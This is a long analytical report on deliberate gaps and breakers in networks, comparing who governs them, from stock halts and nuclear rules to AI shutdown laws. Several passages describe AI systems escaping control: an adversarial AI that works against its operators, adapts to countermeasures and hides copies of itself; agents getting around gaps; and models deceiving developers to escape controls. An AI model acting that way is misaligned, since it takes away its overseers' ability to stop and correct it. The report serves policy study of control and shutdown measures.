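All these methods start from a complete map of the network, so an unrecorded connection can lead a planner to put gaps in the wrong places even if the calculation is correct. In the head-office example, suppose a maintenance firm once ran an unrecorded line between the branch with 40 computers and the branch with 20. The planner blocks the gateways to the 40 and the 30, expecting to save 70 computers. The fire enters the branch with 20, crosses the line and burns the 40 as well, so only 30 survive. A planner who knew about the line would have blocked the 40 and the 20 and saved 60.

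Owners of real systems make this mistake too. Cloudflare, for instance, learned only from its November 2025 outage that changing database permissions could break its bot-detection file.

It is unclear how common such ignorance is. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, cites experts who say that many organisations do not know which encryption methods their own systems use, but it gives no figure. This matters for placing gaps because systems that share an encryption method can fail together.

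Carlson and Doyle suggest one reason maps stay incomplete. A well-designed system behaves simply and predictably in normal conditions, so its users take the machinery underneath for granted, and even specialists find it hard to tell in advance which details matter. If they are right, long reliable service makes people less aware of what a system depends on.

A planner can partly allow for links missing from the map by choosing a boundary that cuts few links. If the map omits one link in twenty, at random, a boundary that has to cut 20 links has a 36 percent chance of being complete, compared with 77 percent for one that cuts five. A boundary that cuts fewer links is therefore preferable even if another looks slightly better on the map. However, the missing links are probably not random, because temporary lines and suppliers' connections are more likely to be left off the map than the main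 cables, and they tend to cluster at busy sites.

The other way to find a link missing from the records is to disconnect the system and see what stops working. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of test, which finds the dependencies that matter but can miss an unused line that an intruder could exploit. To find such a line, someone has to try to get across the gap.

### How gaps decay

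Plants grow back in a forest firebreak. Demange and colleagues explain that crews have to clear it every year, which is expensive, and that the cleared strip favours invasive plants. These drawbacks are part of the reason nobody can put firebreaks everywhere.

People close gaps in automated systems because they need to get work done, as with the modems at small water utilities and the safeguard that Microsoft's staff bypassed in October 2025. AI agents also get around gaps, as OpenAI's did with their message board. These cases show that gaps decay, but not how fast. Measuring the rate would require testing the same gaps every year and counting the new holes.

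A single flaw can make a carefully placed gap fail. In Carlson and Doyle's designed forest, one tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. An extra tree makes little difference in a randomly planted forest, which doesn't rely on barriers. Carlson and Doyle note that a designer can protect against such flaws by planting less densely than the ideal, though this reduces the yield somewhat.

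Regular testing limits how long a hole in a boundary stays open. Suppose someone opens a hole once every two years on average, and each test finds all the open holes, which are repaired immediately.

| Tests | Share of the time with at least one hole |
|---|---|
| None for ten years | 80% |
| Once a year | 21% |
| Every three months | 6% |

The rate of one hole in two years is an assumption, and real tests miss some holes. But after a few rounds of testing, a planner can replace the assumed rate with one measured from the holes found.

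New links also change which places matter most. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, ranking the points again after every removal cut the share of disconnected points from 20 to 16 percent. Their networks changed only because of the removals, but the same probably holds for networks that change for other reasons. The quick methods take seconds, so an owner with an up-to-date map could redo the whole plan every month, though moving the physical gaps would take much longer.

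Attackers make change a bigger problem because they look for places left unprotected, as in the July 2026 attacks on water utilities. Odds based on past incidents are little help, since attacks shift towards whatever the planner has neglected. In the two-region example, an attacker who can see the plan starts the fire in the region with 2.5 firebreaks and destroys 0.40, compared with at most 0.20 under the even split.

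### Rules for a planner who knows little

Even spacing is the right plan when every place is equally likely to burn. Carlson and Doyle find that the ideal forest then consists of patches of equal size. Even spacing also limits the worst-case loss best if the regions are alike. If they differ, the worst-case loss is smallest when a fire would do equal damage in each region. For example, if a fire in the first region destroys twice as much as one in the second at the same spacing, splitting ten firebreaks 6.7 to 3.3 limits the loss to 0.30 wherever the fire starts. An even split risks a loss of 0.40 in the first region.

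A planner who can narrow the odds to a few plausible forecasts should use them. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a statistics paper, considers a similar problem: how to divide a fixed number of measurements among four groups without knowing how large each group will be in the population of interest. A plan that allowed for three possible mixes had a worst-case margin of error of 0.073, compared with 0.079 to 0.090 for plans tuned to just one of the mixes. The plan for all three gave each group between 10 and 41 percent of the measurements, far from an even split. This is only an analogy for gaps, but the reasoning about limited resources and uncertain odds is the same.

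| Rule | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a quick method and do not wait for the best answer | Tests on 185 networks | Covers contact cascades only |
| Space gaps for equal damage when the odds are unknown | Mathematical models | No trial on a working system |
| Accept a slightly lower average to avoid ruin | One simulated forest | The cost may be higher elsewhere |
| Prefer boundaries that few links cross | Arithmetic, and several failures through a forgotten link | Assumes links go missing at random |
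| Test every gap regularly | Upkeep of real firebreaks, and several gaps that people bypassed | No measured rate of decay |

Of these rules, regular testing probably deserves the most confidence, although no controlled study supports it. It does not depend on a forecast or a complete map, and each test produces evidence about the system the planner has to protect. Even spacing has the strongest mathematical support, but its assumptions are the easiest to break because it needs somebody who can put a gap anywhere, and on most networks no single owner can.

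## Who decides where the gaps go today?

On most networks, each owner decides where to put gaps in its own part, and nobody else has to agree. For stock exchanges, nuclear plants and large British banks, a regulator or a legislature makes some of the decisions. Very little binding law covers stopping an AI system that is already running. When a failure passes from one sector to another, often no organization has authority over the connection between them.

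### The operator alone

Software and cloud companies usually choose their own gaps. They can do this because they own the equipment and because of the contracts their customers accept. Cloudflare, for instance, decided by itself which settings changes to release in stages and which customers should get them first. It had the new system working less than five months after its second outage, and it could change the stages again without asking anyone. Customers who disagree can complain or switch suppliers.

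Regulators have some influence over the gaps between banks and their cloud companies. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, European supervisors oversee the cloud companies on which the financial sector depends most. These supervisors can only recommend that a cloud company make changes, but as a last resort a bank's own supervisor can impose a gap that neither company chose by ordering the bank to suspend its use of the service.

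### Exchanges propose, the SEC approves

US stock exchanges write their own trading rules, including the market-wide halt, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether each rule may take effect. Under a 1934 law, an exchange files its proposed wording, and the SEC publishes it for comment before approving or rejecting it. The SEC judges whether the rule is consistent with the law's aims, such as preventing manipulation and keeping the market free and open. It does not have to find that 7 percent is the best threshold for a halt.

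The current thresholds for halting trading ran as a trial from 2012, and the New York Stock Exchange asked to make them permanent in July 2021. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) reports that the SEC opened formal proceedings that September because the exchange's testing plan did not commit it to take part in the tests or to keep checking whether the design still suited the market. The exchange rewrote the plan in February 2022. The SEC received no comments and approved the rule on 16 March, two days before the trial would have expired.

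The exchange has to take part in every industry-wide test. Together with the other exchanges, it must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt, and it must review the rule whenever the market falls 5 percent. The exchange had argued that the halts of March 2020 calmed the market, but the SEC called the evidence for this inconclusive. The SEC accepted only that the halts did not appear to have done harm, and approved the rule anyway.

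When the SEC approved the 350-point threshold in January 1997, it said it would work out a way to re-examine the thresholds at least once a year. The circuit breakers probably tripped falsely that October, and the exchanges switched the thresholds from points to percentages the next spring.

The SEC's authority also doesn't extend to the futures markets, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates. The two markets fall together, but S&P 500 futures had a 5 percent circuit-breaker threshold while shares had a 7 percent one. The futures markets changed theirs to 7 percent after an industry task force recommended it.

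The same procedure is now producing rules for overnight trading. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that the SEC has conditionally approved overnight trading on five exchanges, with a start expected by 6 December 2026. The market-wide halt was designed for daytime trading, so the night session needs its own limits. According to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026), the New York Stock Exchange has chosen 20 percent, much wider than the 5 percent band that applies to large companies' shares during the day. Prices probably need more room to move at night because fewer people are trading.

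North American power grids have a similar arrangement. An industry-funded body called NERC writes the reliability standards, including the one that keeps relays from disconnecting a heavily loaded line too readily. In the United States, the federal energy regulator approves each standard or sends it back.

### A regulator by rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the rule for nuclear plants itself, under its power to license reactors. It drafts the text, takes comments and votes. It adopted its cybersecurity rule in 2009, six years after the worm at Davis-Besse.

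The operator still decides much about where the gaps go. Each plant's security plan is a condition of its licence, but the operator needs the commission's prior approval only for changes that would make the plan less effective. A software company, by contrast, can remove a gap as easily as it added one.

Changing the rule is slow. Anyone may petition the commission to change it, as the industry's trade association did in 2014 when it asked for the rule to cover less equipment.

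### A legislature

Parliament put a gap inside Britain's largest banks. In the financial crisis of 2008, losses in investment banking threatened the accounts and payment services that households use. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 therefore made the largest banking groups put their ordinary deposits in a separate company, known as a ring-fenced bank. This company may belong to the same group as an investment bank, but it cannot do most trading on its own account and must be able to keep running if the rest of the group fails. The separation took effect in January 2019, more than ten years after the crisis.

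Parliament set the principle. The Treasury sets the size at which a bank must comply, by an order that Parliament approves, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, writes the detailed rules. The threshold was originally £25 billion of core deposits, mainly those of individuals and small businesses. A fixed sum applies to more banks as deposits grow, a drawback it shares with the old trading halts set in Dow points. In February 2025 the Treasury raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted some groups that do little trading.

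The gap has also moved quickly. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, HSBC bought it over a weekend, and the Treasury used emergency powers to exempt the purchase from some ring-fencing rules. In July 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced a review of the ring-fencing rules, while Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, publicly defended them.

The US Congress has considered the kind of gaps Dan Geer wanted. Senators Angus King and James Risch introduced Senate Bill 79, which he praised in 2018. They pointed to a December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, after which operators restored power by working switches by hand. The bill proposed a two-year programme in which national laboratories and volunteer energy companies would look for weaknesses and test ways, including analog ones, to isolate the most critical controls.

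Congress did not pass the bill on its own, but it included a version, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, in the defence budget law of December 2019. A task force then produced a list of the types of weakness in industrial controls and a model of how such systems fit together. In June 2022 the Department of Energy published a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing equipment so that a cyberattack cannot cause the worst physical consequences. Steffenson's 2026 proposal from Idaho National Laboratory follows the same idea.

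Congress could have required energy companies to install or keep analog backups, but it paid for research and advice instead, so each company still decides for itself.

### What the law requires for AI

The best-known legal requirement to be able to stop an AI system is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The company that supplies such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it, and must enable the people assigned to do so to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) carries out any measures the provider leaves to it. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

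Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The deployer's duty to suspend a system that seems dangerous starts on the same dates.

Systems already on the market by the deadline must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, said that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky added that companies now have a reason to launch their riskiest systems early.

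The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves performance or efficiency. A program that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity might therefore fall outside Article 14, even though its mistakes could empty a tank.

The widest survey of such laws is *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. It examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. The European entry fills two rows here because its parts start at different times.

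| Law | Who can or must stop what | What triggers it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, informatization act | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause | Imminent harm to life or body | 2020 |
| China, rules on generative AI | Providers must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a breach | August 2023 |
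| Korea, AI act | A minister can order a company to end a violation | A breach found by an investigation | January 2026 |
| Vietnam, AI law | Providers must suspend or recall a system where needed, and agencies can order it | A serious incident | March 2026 |
| China, rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop the service, and regulators can suspend it | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach | July 2026 |
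| California, transparency act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer disables labels that mark AI output | August 2026 |
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The Commission's own judgement | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | People overseeing the system can halt it, and deployers must suspend it | Signs of risk | December 2027 |

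By Perez's count, only three of the seven laws, the European, Korean and Vietnamese ones, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others allow steps such as suspending a service or revoking a licence, which may leave the same model running elsewhere. The European stop duties have not started, so only Korea and Vietnam have such a law in force. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no agency has the job of using it.

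The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Under one such law, Texas can suspend a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe. The count of seven may therefore understate how much AI sector regulators can stop.

### A shutdown without a shutdown law

The United States has no federal law on halting AI systems, but the government caused a halt in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of its strongest model, one of them to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to act, and it could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

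The government pointed to a way around the model's safeguards but published no specific security finding. Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and already known. It trained a filter that blocked the method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Perez considers the return better designed than the halt because each step depended on evidence, and notes that almost no law on stopping AI covers how to restart it.

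The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a regular power to order developers above a certain size to stop running their models after a defined incident. Those developers would have to be able to do so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary could act only after harm had happened, and the bill sets no time limit on an order. Congress had not passed the bill when Perez wrote in October.

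State laws in California and New York focus on reporting. Developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither law requires the office that receives the report to act, or gives it the power to interrupt the model.

Perez found that none of the policy frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft requires the developer to include a way to stop a running system. The first three companies' frameworks mostly concern delaying development or release.

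How much the missing law matters depends on the kind of AI. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded cases of AI harm, and in about 80 percent nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but did not happen, and 506 of these lacked legal authority. That share depends partly on counting deepfakes that spread across borders as a legal problem rather than a technical one. Cases involving physical harm or AI agents usually lacked the technical means to stop the system. A law that let an official stop an agent would not help much unless it also required companies to build a way to do it.

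### Two proposals

Perez wants that obligation placed on everyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted. He lists six points: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and a halt at one is only partial. Instructions the model has already sent may still take effect after it stops answering, and an agent that loses one tool may find another. The responsible agency could order cloud companies and others to interrupt a particular activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. It would have to give reasons for each order, which would expire unless renewed.

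Perez expects some stops to fail, and so adds three kinds of gap that do not depend on an official:

- Equipment controlled by an AI agent would carry a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or training.
- Specified actions would wait before becoming irreversible. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, for example, or a company would keep deleted files recoverable for a time.
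- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients or keeping water flowing.

He models the manual control on the red button on an escalator, and he reports a case that shows its limits. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Such a button also works only if somebody is nearby, so it would do little for an unstaffed pumping station and nothing for an agent that trades shares.

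The waiting period seems the most widely useful of the three, because it works even if no one has noticed that the agent is misbehaving. But someone has to look at the held actions before the period ends. Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from a different case, in which AI systems are already operating outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult. The paper distinguishes accidents from adversaries. An accident might be a runaway interaction between many agents, which should end once they are disconnected from each other. An adversary is an AI system that works against its operators, adapts to each measure taken against it and may hide copies of itself.

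Automatic breakers would deal with accidents. Companies would have kill switches and limits on how fast agents can act. Governments would have the power to order emergency shutdowns across sectors, and would have ways to divide national networks ready in advance. International agreements would cover simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. If something damaged or took over a breaker, the system would disconnect. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce such breakers now without much political difficulty, because markets, reactors and grids already have them.

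Against an adversary, officials would escalate one step at a time and keep each step in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. The steps would run from isolating one system, through shutting data centres and parts of the network, to switching off electricity. Gruetzemacher reserves the decision to cut power for the highest political level, because it could endanger billions of people, and concedes that leaders might not get reliable confirmation in time.

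China's short-lived stock market breaker suggests that "low political cost" is optimistic, at least for breakers that act across a whole country. Gruetzemacher leaves incident detection out of scope, so the proposal does not specify what the breaker would measure, which is the hard part with AI agents. Disconnecting by default also lets an attacker cause an outage simply by damaging the breaker. That risk may be acceptable for a company's AI agents, but not for a hospital that depends on them and has no fallback. Perez's minimum services would complement the proposal by making it safer to disconnect by default.

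### How the arrangements compare

| Who decides | Time taken in the worked case | Knowledge of the system | Who can hold them to account | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Under five months to rebuild a release system | Best | Customers, and courts if a contract allows | Everywhere the company operates |
| Exchanges with the SEC | Eight months to approve a rule on trial since 2012 | Good, and the SEC checks the industry's evidence | The SEC, public comment and courts | US shares, with futures matched by agreement |
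| Nuclear regulator | Six years from the worm to the rule | Good, through licences and inspections | Congress, public comment and courts | US reactors |
| British Parliament | Over ten years from the crisis to the separation | Borrowed from the Treasury and the Bank of England | Voters and published reviews | Banks in Britain |
| US government, June 2026 | Reportedly 90 minutes | Disputed by the company | Unclear, since the order is unpublished | In effect worldwide |

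The times are for different tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. A slow authority can still create a gap that takes effect quickly. For example, the SEC took months to approve the market-wide halt, but nobody has to authorise it on the day. A slow authority is a bigger problem when the system changes faster than the rule, as AI models do.

Operators know their systems best, but they also have a stake in the decision. Perez points out that the EU AI Act has the same weakness, even though it is a law. A deployer must suspend a system if it suspects that following the instructions for use is dangerous, but the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. The SEC and the nuclear regulator also depend on industry for information, but they can question what they are told before a rule or plan takes effect.

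### The connections that nobody governs

A company can act across borders, but only on its own part of the system, while a regulator can act only within its own sector and territory. Ruhl sees these limits as the greatest obstacle to governing cascades. Cascades cross between federal, state and local authorities, and between agencies that each cover one subject, and may do so in less than a second. If the agencies have to consult one another before acting, the consultation can make the failure worse.

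The false tweet of 2013 started on Twitter, which the SEC does not regulate, and reached brokers, which it does. The SEC could perhaps have required brokers to check a headline against a second source, but no agency was responsible for the whole path from the news account to the market. Similarly, an energy regulator can require a grid to be able to split into islands without being responsible for the internet exchanges that would lose power.

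Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or changes it substantially, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The firm that built the model and still runs it then only has to cooperate. Perez observes that the duty to act can therefore pass to the party less able to stop the system. Stopping the whole system might require both firms, a cloud company and the deployer, and no law he surveyed requires them to plan for this together.

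Where no one has had the authority to decide, organisations have sometimes cooperated voluntarily. After the Conficker worm began to spread in 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage website names worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left.

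The opposite approach is a single authority. In 2017 a US commission on electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics over a wide area, recommended that the president appoint an "Executive Agent" to protect all national infrastructure. Ruhl sees the appeal, because someone has to be able to order a gap before it is too late, but notes that the commission did not explain whether the agent could give orders to states and private companies, cut off part of a network because of a prediction, or disconnect the United States from a cascade abroad. One authority may also not be enough, since a cascade may begin and end within a single state, where the people nearest to it would act sooner. Ruhl suggests that large systems may need both central and local authorities, but then someone must decide which of them may cut a link when they disagree.

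## Who should decide when a gap protects some people at others' expense?

Many gaps move harm from one group of people to another instead of preventing it, so somebody has to choose who will bear it. It is probably best for a public body to set the priorities in advance and for engineers to apply them in an emergency. California already had a weak version of this arrangement in October 2019, when its largest electricity company cut off power to about two million people to prevent wildfires.

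### California's planned blackouts

In November 2018 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line started the Camp fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. The following autumn the company switched off lines when it expected dry, windy weather, because a line without current cannot start a fire if the wind brings it down. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021), PG&E cut off 735,440 customer accounts between 9 and 12 October and 967,700 between 26 and 29 October. An account is usually a household or a business. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that some customers had no electricity for as long as a week.

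When PG&E shut off power, phones, petrol pumps, lifts, traffic lights and water pumps stopped working, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The company's website failed for most of one shutoff. Over three shutoffs, PG&E gave no warning to about 50,000 customers and 1,100 customers with a registered medical need for electricity, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Holds PG&E Accountable for Flawed Implementation of Fall 2019 PSPS Events*.

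The commission had foreseen much of this. In 2009 it refused to approve a similar plan by San Diego Gas & Electric because the company had not counted the harm to its customers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021) repeats the 2009 list of harms. Phone networks could start to fail after 4 to 12 hours as their batteries ran down, cutting off emergency calls. Pumps that supply water to firefighters would stop, and portable generators could start fires. A shutoff can therefore cause failures in other systems and even add to the fire risk it is meant to reduce.

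The commission concluded there was a strong presumption in favour of leaving the power on, and from 2012 it called shutoffs a last resort. But the companies did not need its permission to cut power. When PG&E cut off about 22,000 customers in June 2019, one designated officer at the company made the decision, according to PG&E (2019).

In its 2021 review, the commission found that the state's three largest electricity companies had considered the danger of fire but largely ignored the danger of cutting off people's power. It thought this might have led to more shutoffs than necessary. PG&E had little financial reason to weigh the harm to its customers. It had entered bankruptcy in January 2019 because of fire claims that it said could exceed $30 billion. It estimated the sales it lost through its 2019 shutoffs at $13.8 million, or about $7 per account per shutoff. The rules also allowed it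 to recover lost sales later by charging all its customers more.

Governor Gavin Newsom demanded that PG&E credit each affected household $100. Whether a company counts $7 or $100 per household would change when it cuts the power. Suppose a shutoff would affect 100,000 households and might prevent a fire that would do $1 billion of damage. At $100 a household, the shutoff costs $10 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the fire by at least 1 percentage point. A company that counts only $7 a household would cut the power even if that lowered the chance by as little as 0.07 points. The $100 came from a political demand, and the harm to somebody on a ventilator is far greater.

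### How the rules changed

Within days of the first large shutoff, the commission told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours instead of 48 and to keep its outages smaller, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages*. Smaller outages were possible because a line through a dangerous area often supplies people outside it. PG&E reported that in the late October shutoff it divided 265 circuits into sections and cut off 967,700 accounts instead of about 1.5 million. Finer gaps harm fewer people, which makes them worth paying for even where the moral question is unresolved.

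In May 2021 a judge at the commission set a penalty of $106 million for the 2019 shutoffs. PG&E had already paid $86 million in bill credits, so it owed another $20 million. The next month the commission ordered all three companies to give up the revenue they lose in future shutoffs until they show that they are weighing the harm properly. After each shutoff they must also quantify the harm to the public and explain the threshold they used. Local governments can now ask the companies for lists of critical facilities in their areas, according to *CPUC Issues Decision on PSPS Mitigation for Utilities* (2021), from the California State Association of Counties.

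The loss of revenue is a weak incentive. At 2019 rates it would cost PG&E about $7 an account, far below any plausible estimate of the harm. The companies cut off customers 26 times in 2020, and the commission found that they had again failed to explain their reasons or give enough notice, according to Courthouse News. Axios' *California regulator to fine utilities $22M over power shutoffs* (2022) reports the fines the commission proposed for that year. These shutoffs came before the stricter rules of June 2021, so they aren't evidence of whether those rules work.

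Customers themselves received little compensation. The commission cannot award damages for lost wages, spoiled food or injuries, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that sought them. The shutoffs also left at least one high-voltage PG&E line carrying current, and on 23 October 2019 it started the Kincade fire, which burned nearly 78,000 acres.

### What counts as a failure, and who may be harmed?

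Ruhl argues that anyone who governs cascades will face questions like California's, however good the engineering is, including which cascades count as failures. When a 2013 tweet falsely reported that the president had been injured, the market's fall was a failure only because the report was false. If it had been true, most people would have thought the market was working properly. Ruhl's other example is the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2010 to 2012 that spread partly through social media. Protesters and the governments they opposed would have disagreed about whether to stop that cascade. A breaker triggered by speed or volume responds the same way whether or not a cascade is a failure, so whoever sets it takes a side in such disagreements in advance.

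In April 2019, after the Easter Sunday bombings killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka, the government blocked social media because it feared more violence. The block may have held back rumours that could have led to reprisals, but it also held back ordinary messages and criticism of the government, which had received warnings of the attacks and failed to act on them. The government's interest in what people could say is a good reason to give someone else a part in such decisions.

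In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch look for gaps that would do less damage to free speech. US courts let a city limit when, where and how loudly people demonstrate, provided the rule ignores what they say and leaves them other ways to say it. Frischmann and Benesch think rules that slow down social media, such as a short delay before any post appears, could qualify on the same basis. A delay of a few minutes would pass that test more easily than a total block, but it would also slow true warnings, which matter most in the first minutes of an emergency.

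Liberties other than speech are also involved. Ruhl expects people to claim that cutting off their power amounts to taking their property, and to object to the sensors and location tracking that could detect a cascade early.

He also asks whether the burden falls on people who are already badly off. A household with solar panels and a battery hardly notices a planned blackout, while one that cannot afford them loses the food in its refrigerator. In the 2008 financial crisis, the weak points in the network were wealthy banks, but much of the harm fell on poorer households that had taken out predatory loans and lost their homes. A planner who looks only at the network would protect the banks and might never consider the households. Medical need is another disadvantage. In October and November 2019, the three Californian companies cut power to accounts that relied on electricity for medical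 reasons nearly 77,000 times, counting repeat shutoffs of the same account.

### Should owners decide?

Owners tend to install too few gaps when other people would get the benefit, as with the insecure cameras behind the 2016 attack on Dyn. They can also use gaps too often when other people bear the losses. In California, PG&E would have paid much of the cost of a fire and almost none of the cost of a blackout, so it had reason to shut off power too often.

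*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) extends Carlson and Doyle's model forest to calculate what happens when many owners each place firebreaks for their own benefit. In the simplest case, the sites form a line and lightning is equally likely to strike any of them. With 10,000 sites and free planting, a single owner does best by leaving one site empty after every 99 trees, and about 98 percent of the sites still have trees after the fire.

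If each site has a different owner, the owner of an empty site will plant whenever the tree has any chance of surviving. Planting joins two stretches and puts all their trees at greater risk, but other people own those trees. Owners stop planting only when one more tree would turn the whole line into a single stretch. In the best case, the last empty site is in the middle and half the trees survive on average. In the worst case, everyone plants and one strike burns everything.

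Their main model is a square grid of 16,384 sites, with lightning most likely near one corner. In separate runs, they divided it equally among 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 16,384 owners. Starting from an empty grid, each owner in turn looked at what the others had planted and chose the planting that gave it the most surviving trees, minus the cost of planting. They repeated this for up to 50 rounds to approximate a state in which no owner could gain by changing only its own plot.

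Separate owners did better than the line of trees suggests. With fewer than 256 owners, the total yield was usually only a little below what a single planner achieved. With more owners it fell steeply, and with 4,096 owners and free planting it was close to zero. Each owner then had only four sites, so a firebreak would have used up too much of its land.

With up to about 1,000 owners, the grid had more firebreaks than the single planner would have built, but in worse places. The planner concentrated them in the corner where lightning was likely. When four owners shared the grid, the three outside that corner did not trust the fourth to contain its fires, so they built their own firebreaks. Neighbours sometimes shared a firebreak that ran across several plots, although nobody had arranged it. With 16 owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly and had little relation to where lightning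 struck.

This even spread helped when the forecast was wrong. When the researchers moved the centre of the lightning to random places, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners lost noticeably less yield than the single planner's forest. But their largest fires grew steadily with the number of owners, even while the average yield held up.

The model supports central planning when owners are too small to build a useful gap, such as a household with one insecure camera, and when the main worry is a rare, enormous cascade. It supports central planning less when there are a few dozen large owners and nobody can predict where trouble will start. The owners' advantage is over an overconfident planner, since a planner who admitted that the forecast was doubtful could also spread the firebreaks more evenly. The figure of 256 owners applies only to the model's grid, and what matters elsewhere is whether each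 owner has enough at stake to give up some of it for protection.

Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried fining owners for every tree planted, to make them take account of their neighbours. When each owner had a single site, a small fine helped a lot, but raising it further added little. With 4 to 64 owners, the fine did not help and sometimes lowered the yield. A fine on trees raises the cost of planting everywhere, but the owners' mistake was mostly in where they left firebreaks.

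The model leaves out the Californian problem, because owners in it can fail to protect their neighbours but cannot protect themselves by cutting off somebody else's supply.

### Boundaries as places to govern

A gap can also make it easier for other people to supervise a system. *Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023) describes governance seams as boundaries or interfaces where deliberate friction gives people a place to set and enforce rules. Its first example is anonymous grading. A school's registrar gives each student a number, the professor marks papers that carry only numbers, and the registrar matches the marks to names afterwards. This is slower than giving the professor named papers, but it keeps the professor from favouring anybody, and a suspicious student can ask to see how it works.

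A firewall between a water company's office and its pumps is a good example of a seam in this sense, because somebody writes its rules, and an inspector can read them and see what has crossed. A speed bump is an obstacle but not a seam, because it slows cars without anybody making decisions there.

Frischmann and Ohm warn that removing a boundary shifts power, often without anyone noticing. In the 1990s Microsoft built its web browser into Windows, arguing that this was more efficient. According to the US government, the change helped Microsoft and hurt Netscape, whose rival browser now had to compete with part of the operating system. The shift is harder to notice when a school sends a laptop home with a pupil. The school and its software suppliers gain influence over the child's evenings, and the parents lose some influence, even if no private information leaks.

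They say a regulator can protect a working boundary that companies have reasons to remove, restore one that a company has removed if supervision has suffered, or draw a new one where nobody is in a position to govern at all. They advise keeping a new boundary as simple as possible. Their proposal for homes would restore a boundary by requiring smart speakers, cameras and vacuum cleaners to keep what they record inside the house, with narrow exceptions such as a message the owner asks to send.

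### Does a boundary make its owner too powerful?

Whoever controls a boundary can use it against rivals and users, and some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Frischmann and Ohm themselves. Twitter let other companies build apps through an official interface, then cut off some that had become popular, perhaps to keep them from competing. In 2023 Reddit raised the fees for its interface, and many of its communities closed to the public in protest. Even the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs let the site's owner, or the firm that supplies the puzzles, decide who gets in.

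AI models raise the same difficulty. Frischmann and Ohm credit OpenAI with offering ChatGPT through a website, where the company can refuse dangerous requests and close a loophole for every user at once. Meta meant to share the weights of LLaMA, the numbers that make up the trained model, only with researchers, but the weights leaked and nobody can recall them. However, OpenAI's arrangement also lets one company decide what its users may ask.

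One reply is that having no boundary does not spread power evenly. Microsoft became stronger when it removed one. Another is that the owner of a boundary need not write all its rules. Microsoft still owned the boundary after the settlement in its case, but it had to publish the interfaces that other firms needed to work with Windows and let users choose to remove its browser.

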